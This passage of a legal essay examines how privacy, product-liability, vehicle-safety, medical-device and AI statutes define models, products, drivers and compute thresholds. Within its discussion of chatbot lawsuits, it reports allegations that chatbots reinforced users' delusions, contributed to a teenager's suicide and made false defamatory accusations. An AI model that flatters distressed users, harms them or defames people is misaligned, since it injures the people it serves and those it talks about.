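| | Hamburg authority | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model file | not processing of personal data | processing, unless the model is anonymous |
| Müller asks for erasure | covers prompts and answers, but not the model | can cover data in the model |
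| The developer trained the model unlawfully and still uses it | the use can be lawful | depends on the case; a regulator can order the developer to erase data or even the model |
| A customer uses that model | the developer's violation is not the customer's | the customer should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation |

The Board's and Hamburg's readings are closer on unlawful training than they appear in the table. The Board agrees that if a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it and unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. Hamburg reaches the same result for every language model because it treats them all as free of personal data.

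Correcting personal data in a trained model is difficult in practice. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave wrong birth dates for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct them. Hamburg's data protection authority acknowledges that developers cannot adjust particular parameters without risking damage to the whole model. Developers can filter the model's answers instead, which may be enough on Hamburg's reading but not on that of the European Data Protection Board. Retraining without the relevant pages is more thorough and much more expensive. The Board requires any order to be proportionate, considering the seriousness of the violation and the cost and feasibility of the remedy, so a regulator is unlikely to order a company to destroy a large model over one birth date.

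The 2026 decisions about named models have not settled whether a trained model contains personal data. On March 18, a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court did so because the Italian regulator had no jurisdiction over OpenAI. The ruling is therefore not legal authority on what ChatGPT's models contain.

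In May, Canadian regulators reached the merits and found that OpenAI's initial training of early models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, broke federal and provincial privacy laws, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Canadian Privacy Regulators’ Joint Investigation into ChatGPT Released*. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported that OpenAI had by then significantly limited the personal information it used to train new models. The finding concerns how OpenAI collected and used data, and a regulator can decide that without deciding whether a model's parameters contain personal data.

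Regulators can also act before the data reach a model. In November, the Irish regulator asked X to stop training on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, and X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

A 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy act provides that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind the amendment, who found it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that these models store private data.

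### Face scans in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers much less than the GDPR. It requires a company to get a person's written release before obtaining a "biometric identifier", which it defines as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". It expressly excludes photographs. The definition does not include birth dates, so Müller would have no claim. People whose data it does cover can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and since *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) they have not had to show any harm beyond the violation.

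Companies that analyze photographs have argued that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act excludes data taken from photographs, and that a "scan" requires the person to be present. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Chicago rejected both arguments. Google Photos had measured faces in uploaded pictures to group pictures of the same person. The judge held that a biometric identifier is a set of measurements used to identify someone, however a company takes them. Facebook settled a similar claim over its photo-tagging feature for $650 million, after the Ninth Circuit let a class action proceed in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019).

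The same reasoning covers datasets. IBM had taken about a million photographs from Flickr, added measurements of the faces, and shared them with researchers to help make face recognition less biased. In *Vance v. IBM* (2020), a federal judge in Illinois largely refused to dismiss a suit by people in the photographs. Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained the dataset, won related cases in 2022 because too little of what they did had happened in Illinois.

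In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit limited what counts as a biometric identifier under Illinois law. Facebook computed a string of numbers, called a face signature, for each face in an uploaded photograph and compared it with stored templates of its users. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends had posted pictures of him. The court held that his face signatures were not biometric identifiers, because an identifier must be able to identify someone and the evidence showed that these could not. The statute lists face scans without that condition, so the court drew it from the word "identifier". Courts in Illinois do not have to follow this reading. It resembles the European question of whether anyone can tell whom the data are about.

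These rulings concern measurements of particular faces, not the parameters of the model that takes those measurements. Under *Rivera*, a face-recognition model looks more like a measuring instrument than a set of measurements. The Act also protects "biometric information", however a company converts or stores it, but only if it is based on an individual's identifier and used to identify that individual. Ordinary parameters apply to every face, so they would rarely qualify. The company that trained the model may still have violated the Act by measuring the faces in its training data.

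A regulator can also require a company to delete a model that doesn't contain anyone's data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the photo app company Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition. The settlement order required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed with users' photographs, whether or not anyone could recover a face from the models.

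## Product, driver and device in safety law

Privacy law protects information, which can be in a filing cabinet or a model, but safety law more often depends on nouns that imply a physical object or a human operator. The maker of a defective "product" may have to pay for injuries even if it was careful. American vehicle standards specify what a "driver" must be able to reach and see. The maker of a medical "device" may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it.

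Chatbots, self-driving systems and models that analyze X-rays don't fit neatly under the words "product," "driver" and "device." Courts and agencies often respond by asking what purpose the word serves in the law. How far they can take this approach depends on the text they are interpreting.

### Software as a service or as speech

In most American states, someone injured by a defective product can recover from the manufacturer without proving negligence, a rule called strict liability. Judges created most of this law, often by adopting section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs. Section 402A does not define "product", but its examples include an automobile, a water heater and a chair.

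A company that writes software for one customer, or runs it on its own servers for many, resembles a service provider such as an accountant more than a manufacturer such as a car maker. People harmed by a service normally have to prove negligence. Software can also resemble a book. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product.

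The publisher in *Winter* had to distinguish its encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which earlier rulings had treated as products. The court compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result its makers designed it for. Both sides in a chatbot case can therefore cite *Winter*, because a chatbot is a tool that produces text.

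*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says that courts have typically viewed software as a service and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and real people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app is a service, and that its output is speech users have a constitutional right to receive.

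In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed. Florida courts follow section 402A, which doesn't define "product", so Conway looked at how judges had treated similar things. They had refused to treat the ideas in video games and in Dungeons & Dragons as products, and they disagreed about social media platforms. In 2022, a Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea it expressed.

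Conway made the same distinction, holding that the app is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions in it. Some of Garcia's complaints were about what the characters wrote about sex and suicide. Others were about the app's design: it did not confirm users' ages, it gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and its characters imitated human mannerisms.

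The order states that Character.AI "is a product" for these claims. *The Listener's First Amendment* understates this by reading the order as treating Character.AI as a product without holding that it is one. Conway was more tentative about speech, writing only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review either point. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

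Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. A parts supplier can be liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and computing infrastructure to Character.AI and helped integrate its models.

That theory has become more important since Character.AI went bankrupt (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A family that cannot collect from an app's maker may still be able to sue the company that supplied the model.

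### Design and content in a chatbot

Conway's distinction works well for social media, where users write the posts and the company designs the feed. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, a trial court in the social media litigation likewise separated liability for content from liability for design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as applying the same reasoning to a chatbot.

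No third party writes a chatbot's replies. The company's training largely determines them, so a design choice can be visible only in what the chatbot says. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a tendency to agree with whatever a distressed user believes is harder to classify. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve suits that allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions.

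A chatbot's habit is closer to design, because an expert can measure it across thousands of test conversations and the company can reduce it by further training, without anyone having to object to a particular idea. The case for liability is weaker when the complaint is about one accurate answer, which resembles a page in a reference book.

In three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be a product at all, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. The first argument is better because it does not depend on excluding every possible defect in the software.

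In another suit over a suicide, Google argues that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Variation alone is a poor reason to exclude them. A car's stability control also responds differently to each skid, and its manufacturer is still responsible for those responses.

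A company that calls a chatbot's output its own speech will also find it harder to disown false statements. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations by its Bard chatbot. Character.AI partly avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech.

Lawyers should be careful about what they cite as a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a "product". The California suits are called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but that name is not a ruling on the question. In April 2026, the issue before Judge Richard Seeborg was whether a federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide should wait for a state suit over Soelberg's killing of his mother. He let the federal suit continue (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

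### The European Product Liability Directive

In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The 1985 directive then in force defined products as movable things and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

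*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the new definition of "product" expressly includes software and digital manufacturing files. Under the preamble, software counts as a product whether it is on a device, in the cloud or supplied as a service, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm.

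In Europe, a family in Garcia's position would therefore not have to prove that the app is a product. They would still have to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, although the directive lets courts presume some of this in difficult cases. They might also have to answer the preamble's statement that information, such as media files, e-books or mere source code, is not a product.

Suppose a chatbot gives the horseradish advice. Its maker would cite *Krone* to argue that the answer is information, not a product. The injured user could reply that the newspaper published a columnist's mistake, while the chatbot's software produced the mistake. The user has the better argument, since the directive makes the software a product and the preamble's examples of excluded information are all fixed content or code. But the Court of Justice has not decided the remaining question, whether a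 chatbot's answer counts as information.

The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to "continue to learn" after it goes on the market. "Learn" has the engineers' sense here, unlike in California's wiretap law, because a product is doing the learning. Under the preamble, if continuous learning substantially modifies a system, the system counts as newly on the market from that moment. This restarts the ten-year period after which the right to compensation normally expires.

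Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after that date, and the old directive continues to govern products placed on the market before it, so neither would have covered a product released on December 9 itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026", which includes that day.

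British law has not followed this approach. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so a claimant in Britain would have to argue that a chatbot running on someone else's server is "goods". That is harder than Garcia's task, because section 402A does not define "product".

### The driver of a car with no steering wheel

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests vehicles to check. Its regulations define "driver" as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how this definition applied to a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals.

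Google suggested that NHTSA could treat provisions about a driver as inapplicable, treat the self-driving system as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position whether or not anyone there could drive. In *Interpretation ID*, a letter of February 4, 2016, the agency accepted the self-driving system as the driver. It reasoned that no occupant could drive the car, so the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

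This did not make the car legal, as the table shows.

| Requirement | The software as driver | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The driver can operate the controls and see the warning lights | the software can operate the controls and receive the warnings electronically | no test for what is "visible" to software |
| A foot control works the main brakes | the software can apply the brakes | no foot control |
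| The turn signal cancels when the steering wheel turns, and also by hand | the steering mechanism can cancel it | no hand control |
| The driver can switch the headlamp beams with a hand or foot | the software can switch them | no hand or foot |

Anthony Foxx, then Transportation Secretary, called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met the standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

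The letter is inconsistent. NHTSA would not read "foot control" as "whatever applies the brakes", because an interpretation may not contradict clear language. But the definition of "driver" is just as clear, and software is not an occupant and does not sit anywhere, so the natural conclusion is that Google's car had no driver. NHTSA had a practical reason to avoid that conclusion, since requirements written for a driver might then have lapsed. That was a good reason to amend the definition, which the agency wrote that it would consider. A court reviewing the letter today would probably not defer to it, because courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only when the regulation is genuinely ambiguous.

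NHTSA later relied on exemptions and new rules. In 2020 it exempted Nuro's small delivery vehicle, which carries no people, from requirements such as mirrors and a windshield. In 2022 it amended the standards on protecting occupants in a crash to define the driver's seat as one with manual driving controls. Someone in the left front seat of a car without those controls must get the same protection as a front passenger. In September 2025 the agency announced plans to revise the standards on gear selection, windshield wiping and lights. The 2022 rule is better than the letter because an inspector can see whether a seat has manual controls without deciding who or what is driving.

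### Traffic tickets for empty cars

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn. They did not write a ticket, and explained online that their citation books had no box for "robot". California's Vehicle Code defines a driver as a person who drives a vehicle or is in "actual physical control" of it. The Code's definition of "person" includes corporations, so a lawyer could argue that Waymo was the driver. But ordinary ticketing procedure is designed for a human who can show a license and sign a promise to appear in court.

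Legislatures have dealt with this in different ways:

- California passed a law, in effect since July 2026, that lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's motor vehicle department.
- Texas provided in 2017 that the owner of the automated driving system is the operator when courts or police assess compliance with traffic laws.
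- Florida made the system itself the operator in 2019, unless the context requires otherwise.
- Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates new roles, including a company responsible for how an authorized vehicle drives and a "user-in-charge" who is immune from many driving offenses while the system is driving.

Florida's wording is closest to NHTSA's letter and shows the letter's main weakness. Although software can stop at a red light, it cannot pay a fine, so another rule has to identify who must pay.

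A human driver sees the warning lights, obeys the traffic signals and is responsible for mistakes. In an empty car, the software sees the lights and obeys the signals, but a company has to take responsibility for mistakes. The meaning of "driver" therefore depends on the provision, and a reading that suits a rule on where to put a warning light can be wrong for a speeding fine.

### Medical devices and intended use

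Under American law, a medical device must be "an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent", or a similar or related article, and its maker must intend it for a purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA infers intent from evidence such as labels, advertisements and the circumstances of sale.

The same model can therefore be a device in one product and not in another. Suppose a company trains a model to detect changes between photographs of skin. The model is not a device if the company sells it to help people compare tattoos, but it probably is if the company advertises that it detects melanoma. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that it does not intend the chatbot for diagnosis, even if many users describe their symptoms to it, but advertising the chatbot as a substitute for a doctor would undermine that argument.

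In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software function from the definition of "device", including some administrative tools, electronic patient records and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle. It also excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, but only if the software does not analyze medical images and the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

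"Basis" is hard to apply to a model with billions of parameters. It could mean the calculation that produced the recommendation, which no doctor can review. It could also mean the medical grounds, in which case software might qualify by showing the patient's test results and the treatment guideline it recommends following. The statute's stated aim supports the second reading, because a doctor needs the medical grounds in order to disagree. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with its recommendation, and a doctor who lacks the time or information to check that explanation is still relying primarily on the software.

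### Whether a device has to be tangible

Laboratories often develop their own tests for diseases and run them in-house. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule treating all such tests as devices, and estimated that it would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories. Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, vacated the rule in March 2025, and the government did not appeal. Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* describes the ruling in detail.

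The FDA argued that a test's reagents and instruments function together as a system, which is a device whether a laboratory or a manufacturer assembles it. Jordan replied that every noun in the definition refers to a physical object, while a laboratory test is a professional service that uses such objects. Surgery to implant a pacemaker also uses devices without being a device itself. Jordan also relied on separate statutes that regulate laboratories, which would have had little purpose if the FDA already had the power to regulate laboratory tests.

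Papagiannopoulos suggests that companies could use this reasoning to dispute the FDA's authority over diagnostic software and AI. The argument that devices are physical objects, taken alone, would exclude any program that a hospital downloads. The 2016 amendment is a strong answer to that argument, because Congress would not have needed to exclude certain software functions from "device" if software were never a device.

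Jordan's distinction between products and services could still matter for a hospital that trains a model and uses it only on its own patients. The hospital is like a laboratory that runs an in-house test, while a company that sells a model to many hospitals is like the maker of a test kit. The analogy is imperfect because the laboratory statutes that supported Jordan's reading do not regulate a hospital's X-ray software.

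### Models that change after approval

Even when a model is clearly a device, the approval process may not suit it. The FDA traditionally reviews a particular design and generally requires a new review for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That works for a hip implant, but a company may want to retrain a model every few months. For years, companies mostly avoided the problem by seeking permission for "locked" models, whose parameters don't change in use.

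In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Suppose a company sells a model that finds collapsed lungs in X-rays. The company could plan to retrain the model on images from new types of scanner, test each version on a fixed set of 5,000 images, and release a version only if it misses no more cases than the one before. Updates within the plan need no new review, but a version that also detects tumors would need one because it has a new intended use.

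This solution works better for a company that releases tested versions of a model than for one whose model keeps adjusting its parameters at each hospital. After a year, fifty hospitals could have fifty different models, and the company would have to show that its plan controls them all. No interpretation of "device" solves that problem, just as calling software a "driver" did not enable it to meet a requirement for a foot-operated brake.

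### When the job of a word is not enough

Considering a legal term's purpose helps most when the text allows more than one plausible reading. Judges had created the defective-product rule at issue in *Garcia* and had never settled what "product" meant, so Conway could compare an app with other things. She noted that Florida courts consider the purpose of strict liability before extending it, but she relied mostly on the comparisons. That purpose supports her result, because an app's maker can test it for dangerous behavior far more easily than a teenager or parent can.

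A judge has less freedom when the statute defines the term. The judge can use the statute's purpose to choose between two meanings of "basis", but not to remove "occupant" from a definition or to read "foot control" as "electronic signal". A functional reading also goes too far if it makes another statute pointless, as Jordan thought the FDA's reading did.

An employee who steers a stuck robotaxi with a joystick from an office is a driver under California's definition, because she is in actual physical control of the car, but not under the federal definition, because she is not an occupant. If she only suggests a route and the software decides whether to follow it, she probably does not meet California's definition either.

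## Drafting definitions for AI statutes

Statutes written for AI define many of their terms, so courts applying them have less need to ask what "model" meant in 1976. Lawyers instead argue about the words in the definitions. Some of these arguments are about arithmetic, because several of the laws depend on how many operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) were used to train a model.

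### Definitions in current AI laws

The EU AI Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Read literally, that covers the taxi model described earlier, which works out the price of a ride from its distance. The European Commission said in guidelines of February 2025 that systems using only very simple statistical methods fall outside the definition, so the taxi model probably does too. The Act's preamble also distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software.

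The EU AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. Generality has no natural cutoff, so the European Commission set a rough one in guidelines in July 2025. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if its training exceeded that number. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and imposes further duties. The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025 left both definitions unchanged.

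California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) builds one definition on another. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on a "broad data set", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

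SB 53 defines "artificial intelligence model" in nearly the same words that the EU uses to define "AI system". Both definitions derive from one by the OECD. SB 53 applies the words to something that is supposed to be only part of a product, while the EU applies them to the whole product. This could matter when a company changes only a chatbot's filter. If "model" includes the filter, the company may have deployed a "substantially modified version" of the model and have to publish a new report on it. SB 53 also defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter in a frontier model, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of the component alone.

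New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed more. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment, signed on March 27, 2026, also made "large frontier developer" depend on revenue instead of computing. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise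 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

| Law | Term | Operations | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | general-purpose AI model | 10^23, as a guide | the Commission, in its guidelines |
| EU AI Act | model with high-impact capabilities | 10^25, as a presumption | the Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
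| SB 53 | frontier model | 10^26 | the legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| RAISE Act | frontier model | 10^26 | the legislature, though a state regulator has broad power to make rules under the Act |

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and it defines training to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning". Engineers distinguish testing from training because a test measures a model without changing its parameters. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction. It defines "training data" as data used to train an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters", and it defines validation and testing data separately. If a company uses a private set of exam questions only to test its model, those questions therefore count as training data under AB 2013 but not under the EU Act.

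### What counts toward a compute threshold

Suppose a company trains a language model in two stages. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, takes 8×10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program favors what scored well, takes another 3×10^25. The total is

8×10^25 + 3×10^25 = 1.1×10^26

A model may cross a threshold of 10^26 operations only if the compute used for pretraining and later training is added together. SB 53 counts both, since it includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If the law had counted only pretraining, the model would fall outside it.

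Even though SB 53 lists reinforcement learning, a company could dispute how much of that computing counts. Much of it usually goes into generating the model's attempts, which doesn't change any parameters. If the attempts took 2.5×10^25 of the 3×10^25 operations, a company that counted only the parameter updates would report a total of 8.5×10^25 and stay below the threshold. That reading is weak, because SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which requires attempts. But a drafter could have prevented the argument with a few more words.

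Other ways of building a model raise the same problem. The figures in the table are invented and are given in units of 10^25 operations, so the threshold of 10^26 operations appears as 10.

| Method | Operations | Narrow count | Wide count | Better reading of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8 for pretraining, 3 for reinforcement learning | 8 | 11 | wide |
| Synthetic data | 8 for training, 3 for generating the training text | 8 | 11 | probably narrow |
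| Distillation | 2 for the new model, 20 for the larger one it imitates | 2 | 22 | narrow |
| Merging | 7 for a shared original, 2 for each of two versions | 9 | 11 | unclear |

Synthetic data is training material that another model has written. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. A model with 500 billion parameters that writes 30 trillion tokens uses

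2 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 3×10^25

operations, which is too much to ignore. SB 53's list doesn't mention this work. The preamble to the EU Act does, counting "synthetic data generation" along with pretraining and fine-tuning.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can have much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost, but it has its own parameters and is hard to describe as a modification of the larger model. The original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. SB 53, whose coverage rules New York now follows, has no such clause.

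Merging combines the parameters of two models, for example by averaging them, and takes almost no computing. SB 53 refers to "a preceding foundation model", so its drafters apparently expected a model to have one ancestor. A court would have to decide whether to add together the computing used to train both models. If both were built from the same original model, the court should not count the original's training twice.

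A model's training can also be split between companies. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9.5×10^25 operations, and another fine-tunes it with 1×10^25 more. The result has taken 1.05×10^26, so it is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so the companies could argue that this model has no frontier developer because neither of them used enough by itself. The state would reply that the original run counts toward the second company's total because the statute includes it in the model's total. Both readings are possible. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address this situation directly by generally treating a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute.

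### Frontier models below the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. Those models are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53, even on a wide reading of its list, unless the list also covers work that Anthropic left out of its count.

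A developer that has trained one model above the computing threshold remains a frontier developer and is still covered by SB 53. A commenter on the same post thinks Anthropic's largest models are probably above the threshold. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified *frontier model*. A company could use better methods to train a model as capable as last year's largest with computing below the threshold, and it would not have to publish a report on that model.

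Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably check whether a model is above or below the threshold.

One alternative is to measure what training achieves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A legislature could borrow the idea. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A statute that used only this measure would therefore exclude reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that SB 53 expressly counts.

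### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. A law is too vague if it doesn't give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it requires, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement.

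On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The table compares the vagueness arguments in xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) with the judge's answers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

| Words attacked | xAI's argument | Bernal's answer |
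|---|---|---|
| "dataset", "data point" | undefined; could mean each separate collection, or everything public on the internet | xAI used "dataset" easily in its own complaint and did not allege that the industry finds it ambiguous |
| "high-level summary" | could mean 100 words or 100 pages | not perfectly clear alone, but a precise list of topics follows |
| "not limited to" | no way to know what else to disclose | a law with no list at all can be clear enough, so an open-ended list probably is |
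| "train" and "development" | companies use far more datasets to develop a model than to train it | needs more evidence, including on how the industry uses the words |

Bernal's point about the complaint is fair but limited. A company can easily use "dataset" in an argument and still not know whether a billion web pages are one dataset or thousands. The list helps more with that question than the word "dataset" does, because the law allows general ranges for the number of data points.

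xAI's best argument rests on the difference between training and development. Suppose a company buys a collection of medical records, examines it and decides not to use it. The collection may have played a part in developing the model, but nobody trained or tested the model on it. Expert testimony on how engineers use the two terms could help here, and Bernal left that option open.

Bernal treated xAI's challenge as limited to how AB 2013 applies to xAI, although xAI's motion called the law vague "both facially and as applied". Bernal therefore declined to decide how the law treats models that a company licenses from others, because xAI had not alleged that it has any.

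xAI's motion may also turn up in other cases. It explains that companies put datasets into their models "so that they can memorize and then extrapolate from the information". A copyright owner suing xAI would be glad to quote that, though it is a lawyer's summary and not the result of a test.

Eight days after Bernal's ruling, the Ninth Circuit reached a different result on another California technology law, which protects children online. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the judges found that the law's restrictions on using data and its ban on manipulative design were probably too vague. The law refers to uses of data that are "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and a company has to guess what a court will consider detrimental, whereas it can look up when it collected a dataset.

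xAI appealed, and Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its view that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom". California's reply concentrated on free speech, calling the disclosures "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit again for a reversal on November 18, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* For now, AB 2013 remains enforceable, but no court has finally upheld it.

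### Describing an operation or using a label

A drafter can use an industry label, such as "foundation model", or describe what happens, as the EU Act does with "fitting its learnable parameters". A label is short, and the companies that have to comply recognize it, but its meaning can change, and a company can start calling its product something else. A description lasts longer and gives an expert something to test. The usual problem with a description is that it covers too much, since the taxi model also fits a parameter to examples. A drafter can narrow it by adding a condition about size or use.

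California may soon have to choose a definition of "recursive self-improvement". *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 press release from the Governor of California, recommends a power to cap it. The release describes it once as AI that can develop more powerful versions of itself, and elsewhere as a model that designs its successor "without human input". Suppose a model designs its successor and an engineer approves the design with one click. The first description covers this case, but the second arguably does not, so a company could avoid a cap based on the second by keeping the engineer. A statute would do better to list the steps that matter, such as choosing the training data, writing the training program and deciding to start the run, and to specify how many of them a person must control.

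### Fixing a number or delegating it

A number in the statute gives companies notice, so they can plan around it before training starts. When the number goes out of date, an agency can update it faster than a legislature can. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition burdens relatively harmless models.

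Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general revise its definitions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The final version only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature each year, with the first report due on January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria if the statute settles what counts toward it, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders would have difficulty verifying whether a company has crossed it.

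The best compromise is probably to put a numerical threshold in the statute and let an agency raise or lower it within stated limits, with several months' notice. In the United States after *Loper Bright*, the statute should grant that power expressly, because a general power to make rules is likely to lead to disputes over whether it covers changing the threshold.

### Borrowing a definition

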